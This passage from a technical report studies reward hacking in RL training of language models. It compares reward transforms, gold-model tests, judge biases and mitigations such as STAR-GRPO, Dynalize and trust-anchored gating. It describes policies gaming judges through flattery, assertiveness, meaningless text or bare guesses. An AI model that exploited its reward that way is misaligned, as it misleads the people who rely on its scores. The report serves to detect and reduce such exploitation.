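At step 400, run A's win rate is 14 points higher than the control's. But the two have the same win rates at KL divergences of 4, 8 and 16, so run A is on the control's curve and has not moved as far along it. If it continues along that curve, its win rate will also be 52 per cent at a KL divergence of 32. A team could get the same 70 per cent by stopping the control at step 200, which takes 100 fewer steps.

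Run B lies above the curve. It wins 74 per cent at a KL divergence of 8, where the control wins 70, and 75 per cent at 16, where the control wins 66. Its 23-point lead at step 400 still exaggerates the benefit, because only 9 of those points come from a better policy at the same KL divergence. The other 14 come from run B having a lower KL divergence than the control at that step.

Comparing runs at equal raw score tests whether the same score still corresponds to the same quality. Suppose run B has a raw score of 2.5 and a win rate of 75 per cent at step 400, while the control had the same score and a win rate of 70 per cent at step 200. Less of run B's score then comes from exploitation than of the control's. If the control's win rate had also been 75 per cent, stopping it at step 200 would have been just as good.

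Neither comparison is enough alone. A transform could lower the raw score at every KL divergence without improving any response. While quality was still rising, that transform would look better at equal raw score, because its policy would have moved further by the time it reached that score. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. It also tends to grow with response length, so a policy can look more distant just because it writes longer answers.

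Both runs need the same learning rate, but that alone doesn't equalise their updates. One remedy is to multiply the transformed advantages by a constant so that their mean square matches the control's at the start of training. This also gives the KL penalty about the same relative weight in both runs. The constant needs to stay fixed after that, because adjusting it throughout the run would undo the saturation, as GRPO's rescaling does.

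A second control, trained on the raw score at half the learning rate, is worth running. If it matches the transformed run, the transform has only slowed training. The learning rate should stay constant after the warm-up, because a rate that decays to zero flattens every curve by the end of training.

### A gold reward model in place of true quality

The outside judge also makes errors, which limit what the test can show. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem by defining the scores of a strong reward model, the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a weaker reward model learns from those labels. The policy trains on the weaker model's scores, while the gold model scores every checkpoint. The experimenter knows the true quality of every response and can easily draw the whole curve.

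Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in 2022. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β isn't the KL coefficient). The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). This suggests a compact way to report a test. A transform that only slows training leaves α and β unchanged, while one that reduces exploitation should lower β, which raises the curve at large distances and moves its peak outwards. They fitted the formula to policies trained on raw scores, so a team should first check that it fits the transformed run.

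*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the curve and its peak must also depend on how many comparisons the weaker reward model was trained on, so a KL limit that works for one reward model may be wrong for the next one.

Wang, Du and colleagues applied the design to group-based training. Their gold score averages the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with RLOO for 600 steps, using eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.005. They ran three seeds for each combination of policy and reward model. Every ten steps, they scored responses to 500 held-out prompts.

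They put both scores on a common scale and calculate what they call the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in raw score)

The index is 0 if the gold score rises as much as the raw score, 1 if the gold score doesn't rise, and more than 1 if it falls. In one run the index grew from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. By the end of training, its averages for the four combinations ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. The index is unstable when the raw score has barely moved, so it is calculated only when the raw score has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, which a strongly bounded run might not reach.

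The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. A team testing a transform with this design would want the weaker penalty or a longer run, so that the score declines in the control run and they can see whether the transform prevents it.

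These experiments all used raw scores. The most direct test of whether a transform reduces exploitation would be to add a second set of runs with the transform and compare gold scores and capture indices at equal KL divergence. RLOO suits this test well because a squashed reward can saturate under it.

The gold model is itself a neural network, and a higher gold score usually but not always means a better response. Two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with it on about 86 per cent of 444 pairs. Its labels also lack the disagreement found among people, and a reward model trained on them may make different errors from one trained on human preferences.

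When answers can be checked, a team can use correctness as the gold score and keep it out of training. *Better Call Reward* and *Reward Under Attack* did something similar by tracking accuracy alongside the trained reward. Correctness provides ground truth for only one aspect of quality and is of little use for fiction or counselling.

### Changing only the transform

The other well-controlled design doesn't need a gold model. It keeps the reward model fixed and changes only how its scores are transformed, as Pref-GRPO's ablation did by converting one model's scores to win rates. Testing a pairwise judge this way takes three runs: one on scalar scores, one on win rates computed from those scores, and one on the judge's own verdicts. Comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of the transform, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the judge.

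An inert transform is a useful check on the code. Min-max scaling should change almost nothing under GRPO with z-score advantages, and the same is true of a sigmoid applied before ranking. If such a run differs from its control by more than the variation between seeds, something else has also changed.

A result from one reward model may not hold for another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a model small enough to solve exactly. It compares two flawed rewards with the same maximum error, one that overrates rare, poor outputs and another that overrates a common output. With the first reward, an unrestricted optimizer raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, while an optimizer with only one adjustable parameter ends at 0.60. The restriction helps in that case, but with the second reward the restricted optimizer drives the true reward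 down to 0.04.

In training runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, one reward model led policies to invent facts and another led them to avoid questions, although both were 79.8 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. A transform should therefore pass the test with at least two reward models before a team relies on it.

### How the published studies compare

The table applies these tests to the main study of each of three transforms.

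| Test | PAR | GOPO | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison at equal KL | No | No | No |
| Comparison at equal raw score | Partly | Yes | No |
| Same reward model in both runs | Yes | Yes | Only in the ablation |
| Control trained into visible exploitation | Yes, in most PPO runs | Not shown | Yes, judging by sample images |
| Human raters | Two authors, PAR run only | No | Only to check the automatic evaluator |
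| Repeated training seeds | None reported | No | None reported |

Fu and colleagues are rated "partly" for comparing methods at equal raw score because they plot win rate against the reward model's predicted preference for several methods, which is close to that comparison. Their human raters saw only responses from PAR policies and the starting model, drawn from checkpoints throughout the run. The ratings support the judge's average verdict on PAR, but the raters never compared PAR with the raw-score policy, and a sample pooled over all checkpoints can't show a late decline.

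Choi and colleagues used several seeds only to generate responses from policies they had already trained, so they measured how much the judge's verdict varies with sampling but not how much it varies between training runs. Wang, Li and colleagues evaluated images for Pref-GRPO with their benchmark and with three quality models not used in training. Their annotators did not compare the trained models with each other.

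Other studies fill some of the gaps:

| Study | Outside judge | Equal KL | Same reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile rewards | Partly (trained on similar preferences) | Yes | Yes |
| GPRS | Yes | No | Yes |
| BRPO | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament-GRPO | No (the training judge) | No | Yes |

The log-sigmoid study comes closest to a full test, although it used PPO. BRPO has the most relevant human evidence, because people compared the two trained policies directly. None of the studies that trained with GRPO or a close variant made the comparison at equal KL divergence. So in the setting where most teams now work, there is little evidence that ranking or squashing does more than change training speed.

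A team can keep the cost of human comparison low by saving it for the end. After choosing two checkpoints at equal KL divergence, it can ask raters to compare their responses to 200 prompts without telling them which checkpoint produced which response. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test can confirm only a large gain.

### What each pattern of curves permits

| Pattern | Conclusion |
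|---|---|
| The transformed reward is flat, the raw score rises and the outside score falls | Exploitation continues, although the training curve no longer shows it |
| The transformed run is better at equal steps but not at equal KL | The transform slows training |
| The transformed run is better at equal KL but not at equal raw score | Stopping the control at the same raw score would do as well |
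| The transformed run is better at equal KL and at equal raw score, over several seeds | The transform reduces exploitation of this reward model |
| The raw score and outside score collapse together in the control only | The transform stabilises training, which is useful but a different benefit |
| Both scores rise in both runs | Neither run has reached the stage that the test is about |

The third pattern is still useful in practice if the transformed run stays near its best quality for longer, as Fu and colleagues claim for PAR. But only the fourth pattern would support a claim that a transform makes the reward model safer to optimise.

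### The plateau as a stopping signal

Fu and colleagues propose using PAR's reward curve to decide when to stop training. In their experiments, the win rate was still high when the reward began to level off, so a team could stop there and run fewer outside evaluations. This is plausible for a bounded reward with a fixed reference, since little reward is left to gain after saturation.

The signal tends to come late, however. Calibration failed at a preference probability of 0.8, where the curve is still rising. If an engineer recognises the plateau only at 0.95, the policy's score lead over the reference has already grown from 1.4 to 2.9, and the scores are unreliable throughout that range.

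A plateau in the reward curve is even less informative under GRPO, because rescaling rewards within each group lets the policy keep changing at nearly full speed while the curve is flat. With ranks or within-group win rates, the curve can't provide this signal at all, because the average in each group is fixed.

A plateau can also mean that the policy has found an exploit that earns the maximum score, so stopping training there can select a useless policy. In one GRPO run in *Reward Under Attack*, the process reward model's score reached its ceiling of 1.0 within 100 steps, while answer accuracy dropped to zero.

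Average reward can also hide exploitation. If the policy exploits the reward model on half the prompts, with a reward of 0.99, and makes no progress on the other half, with a reward of 0.21, the curve levels off at 0.60. A histogram of rewards by prompt would show the two groups.

When the curve plateaus, it is safer to evaluate the policy than to stop training on that basis alone. If the raw score, KL divergence and length have also levelled off, the policy has probably settled, and there is no hurry for the judge to choose among the saved checkpoints. If the raw score is still climbing, the best checkpoint may be an earlier one. A team that can run only two outside evaluations can compare the checkpoint where the plateau begins with one from well before it. A lower result at the later checkpoint means that quality began to fall before the curve flattened.

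## Correcting errors in the ordering itself

If quality still falls after a team has bounded or ranked the scores, a different curve or rank formula is unlikely to help. Neither kind of transform changes the order of the responses, so an exploit with the highest raw score still ranks first. Ranking it lower requires information that the scores don't contain, such as a second assessment of each response, a list of known exploits or new preference data.

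### From a rare exploit to a shared one

How much a transform helps depends on how many responses in the group use the exploit. In the next table, each group has eight responses, and every exploit scores 6.0 while every honest response scores 1.6. Each cell gives the advantage of an exploit, then that of an honest response. The squashed scores use a reference score of 1.6 and mean-centring, and the ranks use GOPO's formula with averaged ties. The last column gives mean-centred win rates from a pairwise judge that always prefers the honest response and calls two responses of the same kind a tie.

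| Exploits in group | Squashed score | Z-score | Rank | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 / −0.06 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 2.00 / −0.29 | −0.50 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.24 / −0.24 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.14 / −1.14 | −0.29 / 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.06 / −0.43 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.29 / −2.00 | −0.07 / 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |

A transform can limit how much the policy gains from an exploit while exploits are rare. It can't help the policy recover once they are common, because the only response without the exploit gets the most negative advantage in its group. If all eight responses in a group share the exploit, comparing them doesn't make it less likely, even with an accurate judge. Only a KL penalty or another term from outside the group can then make the exploit rarer.

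The counselling run that Baldo and colleagues trained on the raw score came close to this stage. By the end, more than 90 per cent of its replies to held-out prompts contained at least one of 20 unwanted patterns. The average reply contained more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. Different replies can contain different patterns, so replies within a group may still have differed in which patterns they contained. A single pattern is harder to remove once nearly every response contains it. If 99 per cent of responses contain it, 85 per cent of groups of 16 will have no response without it.

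### How stable pairwise verdicts are

A pairwise judge can rank an exploit below the honest responses, but it also makes errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the harder half of the test, all six answers came from one model, as they do in a training group. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders.

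In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, reversing the order of each pair changed Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's verdict 25 per cent of the time, Qwen3-4B's 44 per cent and Llama3-8B's 76 per cent. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were also inconsistent, on up to 33 per cent of pairs. Asking a judge to write its own criteria first reduced its inconsistency by about a sixth.

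These figures combine order bias with random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) isolated the bias and found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its response comes first than when it comes second. If a script always shows the lower-numbered response first, a bias of that size gives the first of eight equally good responses an expected win rate of 0.54 and the last one 0.46. The policy can't exploit this because it doesn't control the numbering. Order bias therefore mostly adds noise, and judging each pair in both orders removes most of it.

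Verdicts can also contradict one another across several responses. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge and found contradictions in 15.2 per cent of the small sets of responses it tested. Some were cycles, like the earlier example with A, B and C. Most involved ties, where the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, which probably produced some of these contradictions. Using the judge's probabilities instead, for example by adding those of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and choosing the largest total, reduced the share to 4.4 per cent. The average probability of winning, suggested earlier as a reward, needs no cut-off between a win and a tie.

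Contradictions are likely to be common in training groups, because the responses come from one policy and tend to be similar. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that contradictions generally became more frequent as the compared models got closer in performance, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them than GPT-4-Turbo. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini scored responses separately, the two in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. When it had to choose between them, it still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed from one repetition to the next.

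### Surface features

The policy can exploit a judge's preference for a surface feature, which it can't do with order bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences in four open models used as judges. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but only 9 per cent of the time when the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The three features had nearly the same effect.

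In a second test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether responses followed the formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. Scores given separately were tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

Separate scores may look robust partly because they are coarse. When a scale gives most responses the same score, a change in tone doesn't affect the score, but a small real improvement may not either, and a group of identical scores gives GRPO no learning signal. Some of the pairwise flips may also have come from the rewording itself rather than the added feature. Still, the gap between 35 and 9 per cent is large enough that a team should run the same test on its own judge before training, with a neutral rewrite as a control.

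Anand's results were more favourable to pairwise judging. He measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far differences between systems' average scores reflect the systems themselves rather than one judge's leanings. When a single judge scored answers separately, this measure could not exceed 0.60 to 0.79, depending on the benchmark, however many test questions were used. With six current judges as the pool, the limits were 0.80 to 0.93. Pairwise comparison in both orders raised the limit to 0.99. The two findings are compatible, because judges who all wrongly reward assertive answers would still agree with one another, and their shared preference would not lower Anand's measure.

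A judge can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who trained judges on human critiques, found that 26 per cent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct verdicts and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match a person's, so some of the flawed critiques may have been valid but different. If a judge relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany good responses, the policy can produce that cue without writing a good response.

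### Gains that disappear under another evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges with 1.7 billion parameters and evaluated them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their training judges, but the larger model's scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low level. Its scores for policies trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less. For creative writing, however, Raychev and colleagues found that non-reasoning judges usually produced the higher peak, so reasoning does not reliably make a judge safer to train on.

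Checkable answers give firmer evidence because evaluating them doesn't require another model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which policies trained on school mathematics raised the judge's pass rate while their accuracy stayed flat. The errors also misled judges from other model families. In the paper's own tests, exploits found against two larger judges partly worked on a judge from another family, while those found against the smallest judge hardly worked. An evaluator from a different family may therefore still share some of the training judge's errors.

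*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures this kind of failure by counting the wrong responses that the judge accepts, sorted by type, every ten steps of a GRPO run. The paper defines exploitation as beginning when one type exceeds its starting share by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. Subtracting the starting share separates what the policy learned from errors the judge was already making. In one run, the policy produced only 5 responses of the relevant types in 76,800 samples, and no exploitation followed. A judge's error can therefore go unexploited for a whole run if the policy almost never samples a response that triggers it.

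### A second score for every response

*STAR-GRPO* uses disagreement between two scores to decide how much to learn from each response:

1. Score the response with the training reward, then again with a second scorer, called the anchor.
2. Subtract the anchor's score from the training score. If the difference is unusually large, give the response a reliability weight below 1.
3. Estimate the centre of the group's scores using these weights, so that an unreliable score hardly moves it. Estimate the spread over the whole batch.
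4. Turn each response's distance from the centre into a value between −1 and 1, then scale it by the response's own weight and by the group's overall reliability.

The advantage can never exceed the response's weight. In one experiment, where both scores ran from 0 to 1, the weight was

weight = exp(−2 × max(0, difference / 0.1 − 1.645))

A difference of 0.1 leaves the weight at 1, a difference of 0.2 lowers it to 0.49, and a difference of 0.4 lowers it to 0.009.

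Applying the weights before computing the centre protects honest responses from large negative advantages. Suppose seven honest responses score 0 and one exploit, with a weight of 0.1, scores higher. Multiplying ordinary z-scores by the weights reduces the exploit's advantage to 0.26 but still gives each honest response −0.38. STAR-GRPO gives the exploit at most 0.1 and keeps the honest responses within about 0.014 of zero.

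The method also slows learning from an exploit that the whole group shares. If every weight is 0.5, all the advantages are halved, and if the weights are low enough, training skips the group. But the method doesn't reverse the learning, because the weights never turn a positive advantage negative.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored responses against written criteria, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite served as the anchor without seeing the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently evaluated the results. Claude's score was 0.317 for STAR-GRPO and 0.271 for GRPO, although STAR-GRPO's training score was slightly lower (0.549 against 0.564). GPT-4o-mini credited 22 per cent of the criteria without Claude's agreement under STAR-GRPO, compared with 25 per cent under GRPO.

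This is a real gain on an outside measure, but STAR-GRPO used a second judge and GRPO did not. Training GRPO on the average of the two judges' scores would show whether the weighting adds anything beyond the extra judge.

The other experiment did include a plain transform, which did better than STAR-GRPO. A mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's vocabularies let meaningless text earn high scores. Under GRPO, this faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while responses reached the length limit. STAR-GRPO trained on a corrected score, bounded with tanh, and used the faulty one only to set the weights. The corrected score, measured before bounding, rose by 1.78. It rose by 3.24 under ordinary GRPO trained on the same bounded score, with responses a fifth as long. These results suggest that a team with a more trustworthy score should first try training on it directly, though they don't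 prove that the weighting did harm, because they come from single runs that averaged the loss differently.

STAR-GRPO is most useful when the second scorer is informative but unsuitable as the main reward, for example because it leaves out criteria the task requires. It needs two scoring calls per response. It also fails if both scorers overrate the same exploit by the same amount, since their difference then reveals nothing, as the paper proves. The policy may also learn too little from good responses that the anchor undervalues.

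### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, lowers the reward of specific exploits as they appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model searches recent responses for an undesirable pattern, as described earlier.
2. If the pattern appears in at least two groups and no current penalty covers it, the system adds a penalty, at most one at a time.
3. A smaller judge checks every new response against the whole list.
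4. The reward is the raw score minus 0.5 for each penalty the response triggers.
5. The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

The table gives benchmark results for counselling (out of 6) and creative writing (out of 100).

| Reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Raw score with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

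The higher peaks matter because stopping the raw-score run earlier could not have matched them. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, but two other judges also rated the penalised counselling policy higher late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. Quality still fell somewhat after the peak. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with the raw score rather than with a squashed or ranked version of it, so it is unknown whether Dynalize beats those transforms.

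Training on conversations of up to four replies put the policy's repetition in the reward model's input, but the raw score alone still led to the same decline. Adding penalties again prevented most of it.

The size of the penalty has to suit the reward model's scale. In the earlier group of eight, the exploit scores 3.8 above the best honest response, so it would have to trigger eight penalties of 0.5 to fall behind. As with a length penalty, a team that also squashes the score should subtract the penalty after squashing.

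A penalty also cancels out if every response in a group triggers it, since mean-centring removes any amount they all share. If at least one response avoids the penalised pattern, a large enough penalty on the others can turn its negative advantage into a positive one. Penalties are therefore more useful when added early, while most groups still contain a response that avoids the pattern. Once the pattern is universal, returning to an earlier checkpoint may be quicker.

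Dynalize can act only after an exploit has appeared. Until a penalty explicitly covered replies that began with "Okay", their share in the counselling run grew as it did without penalties. A penalty can also discourage useful behaviour. For example, the counselling penalties cover long explanations of why an exercise works and repeated reassurance, which some patients may need. The policy may also find a variant of an exploit that the written description doesn't cover. The extra judge call for every response is easiest to justify in long runs on open-ended tasks where an outside benchmark has already begun to fall.

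### Protecting one reward from the others

Errors in the ordering can also come from adding rewards together. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues trained policies on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, so the policies learned to output just a guess.

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the easier rewards only when a response earns the most trusted one:

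1. Train briefly on each reward alone, always from the same starting model.
2. Measure how far each of these policies has moved, using KL divergence per token. The reward that moved its policy least becomes the anchor.
3. Restart from the original model and train on the combined reward.

combined reward = anchor × (1 + λ × other reward) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average response length in tokens.

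| Training reward | Solved, 1.7B model | Length | Solved, 4B model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 479 | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| Sum of both rewards | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20.2 | 40 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 17.4 | 29 | 21.2 | 9 |
| Sum of separate z-scores | 15.1 | 9 | 21.7 | 9 |
| Gated reward | 45.3 | 220 | 58.1 | 175 |

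Gating lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, but it shortened responses by a third or more. None of the rescaled sums performed nearly as well. Li and colleagues did not test sigmoids or ranks.

A low weight for brevity doesn't work in GRPO because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. If no response in a group of eight is correct and one is brief, the brief one gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. With mean-centred advantages and a weight of 0.1, it would get only 0.09. The Dr. GRPO run doesn't test this, because both rewards had equal weight.

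The method protects the anchor but can't correct errors in it. In these experiments, the anchor was a program that checks answers, and the other reward moved the policy at least 2.8 times as far in every comparison. A preference reward model doesn't check answers this way, so if a team used "beats the reference response" as the anchor, a response that exploited the model to get a high raw score would pass.

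Gating suits open-ended tasks better with the roles reversed, with a simple program as the anchor and the preference score as the other reward. In translation, for example, a response in the wrong language would receive no reward. The preference score should first be squashed to between 0 and 1, because otherwise a response that passes the check with a very negative score could receive less reward than one that fails. The main extra work is one short training run per reward, which a team can skip if it already knows which reward to trust. If every response in a group fails the check, the policy learns nothing from that group.

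### Retraining the reward model

The most direct way to correct the ordering is to collect preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. The new pairs should compare a response that contains an exploit with a response to the same prompt that doesn't, because a pair in which both contain it provides no training signal about the exploit.

Baldo and colleagues tested a version of this for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to an original set of about 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and had a raw score in the top quarter, while the other response triggered at least one penalty. When they trained a new policy on the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the raw score kept climbing. Most of the exploits it found differed from the earlier ones. Accuracy on test pairs did not predict this failure,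 as it was 78.6 per cent for the new reward model and 78.5 for the old one.

The result shows that correcting a list of known errors isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about repeated retraining with fresh human judgements. The labels came from the penalty list and the old reward model, so they could not correct errors that neither one detected, and the test covered only one round of retraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues updated a reward model continuously while training a judge to write better critiques. The judge performed about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example. They measured the judge's performance rather than exploitation of the reward model, so this only suggests that continuous updating is feasible.

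Retraining the reward model takes more work than a penalty list because it needs new labels and often a new policy run. It makes most sense when the same exploits return in run after run, or when several projects share one reward model. After retraining, the team has to search for exploits again, since the old list may no longer apply. It also has to rescore the reference responses and recheck any fixed ceiling, penalty size or sigmoid steepness, because the new model's scores may have a different offset and scale.
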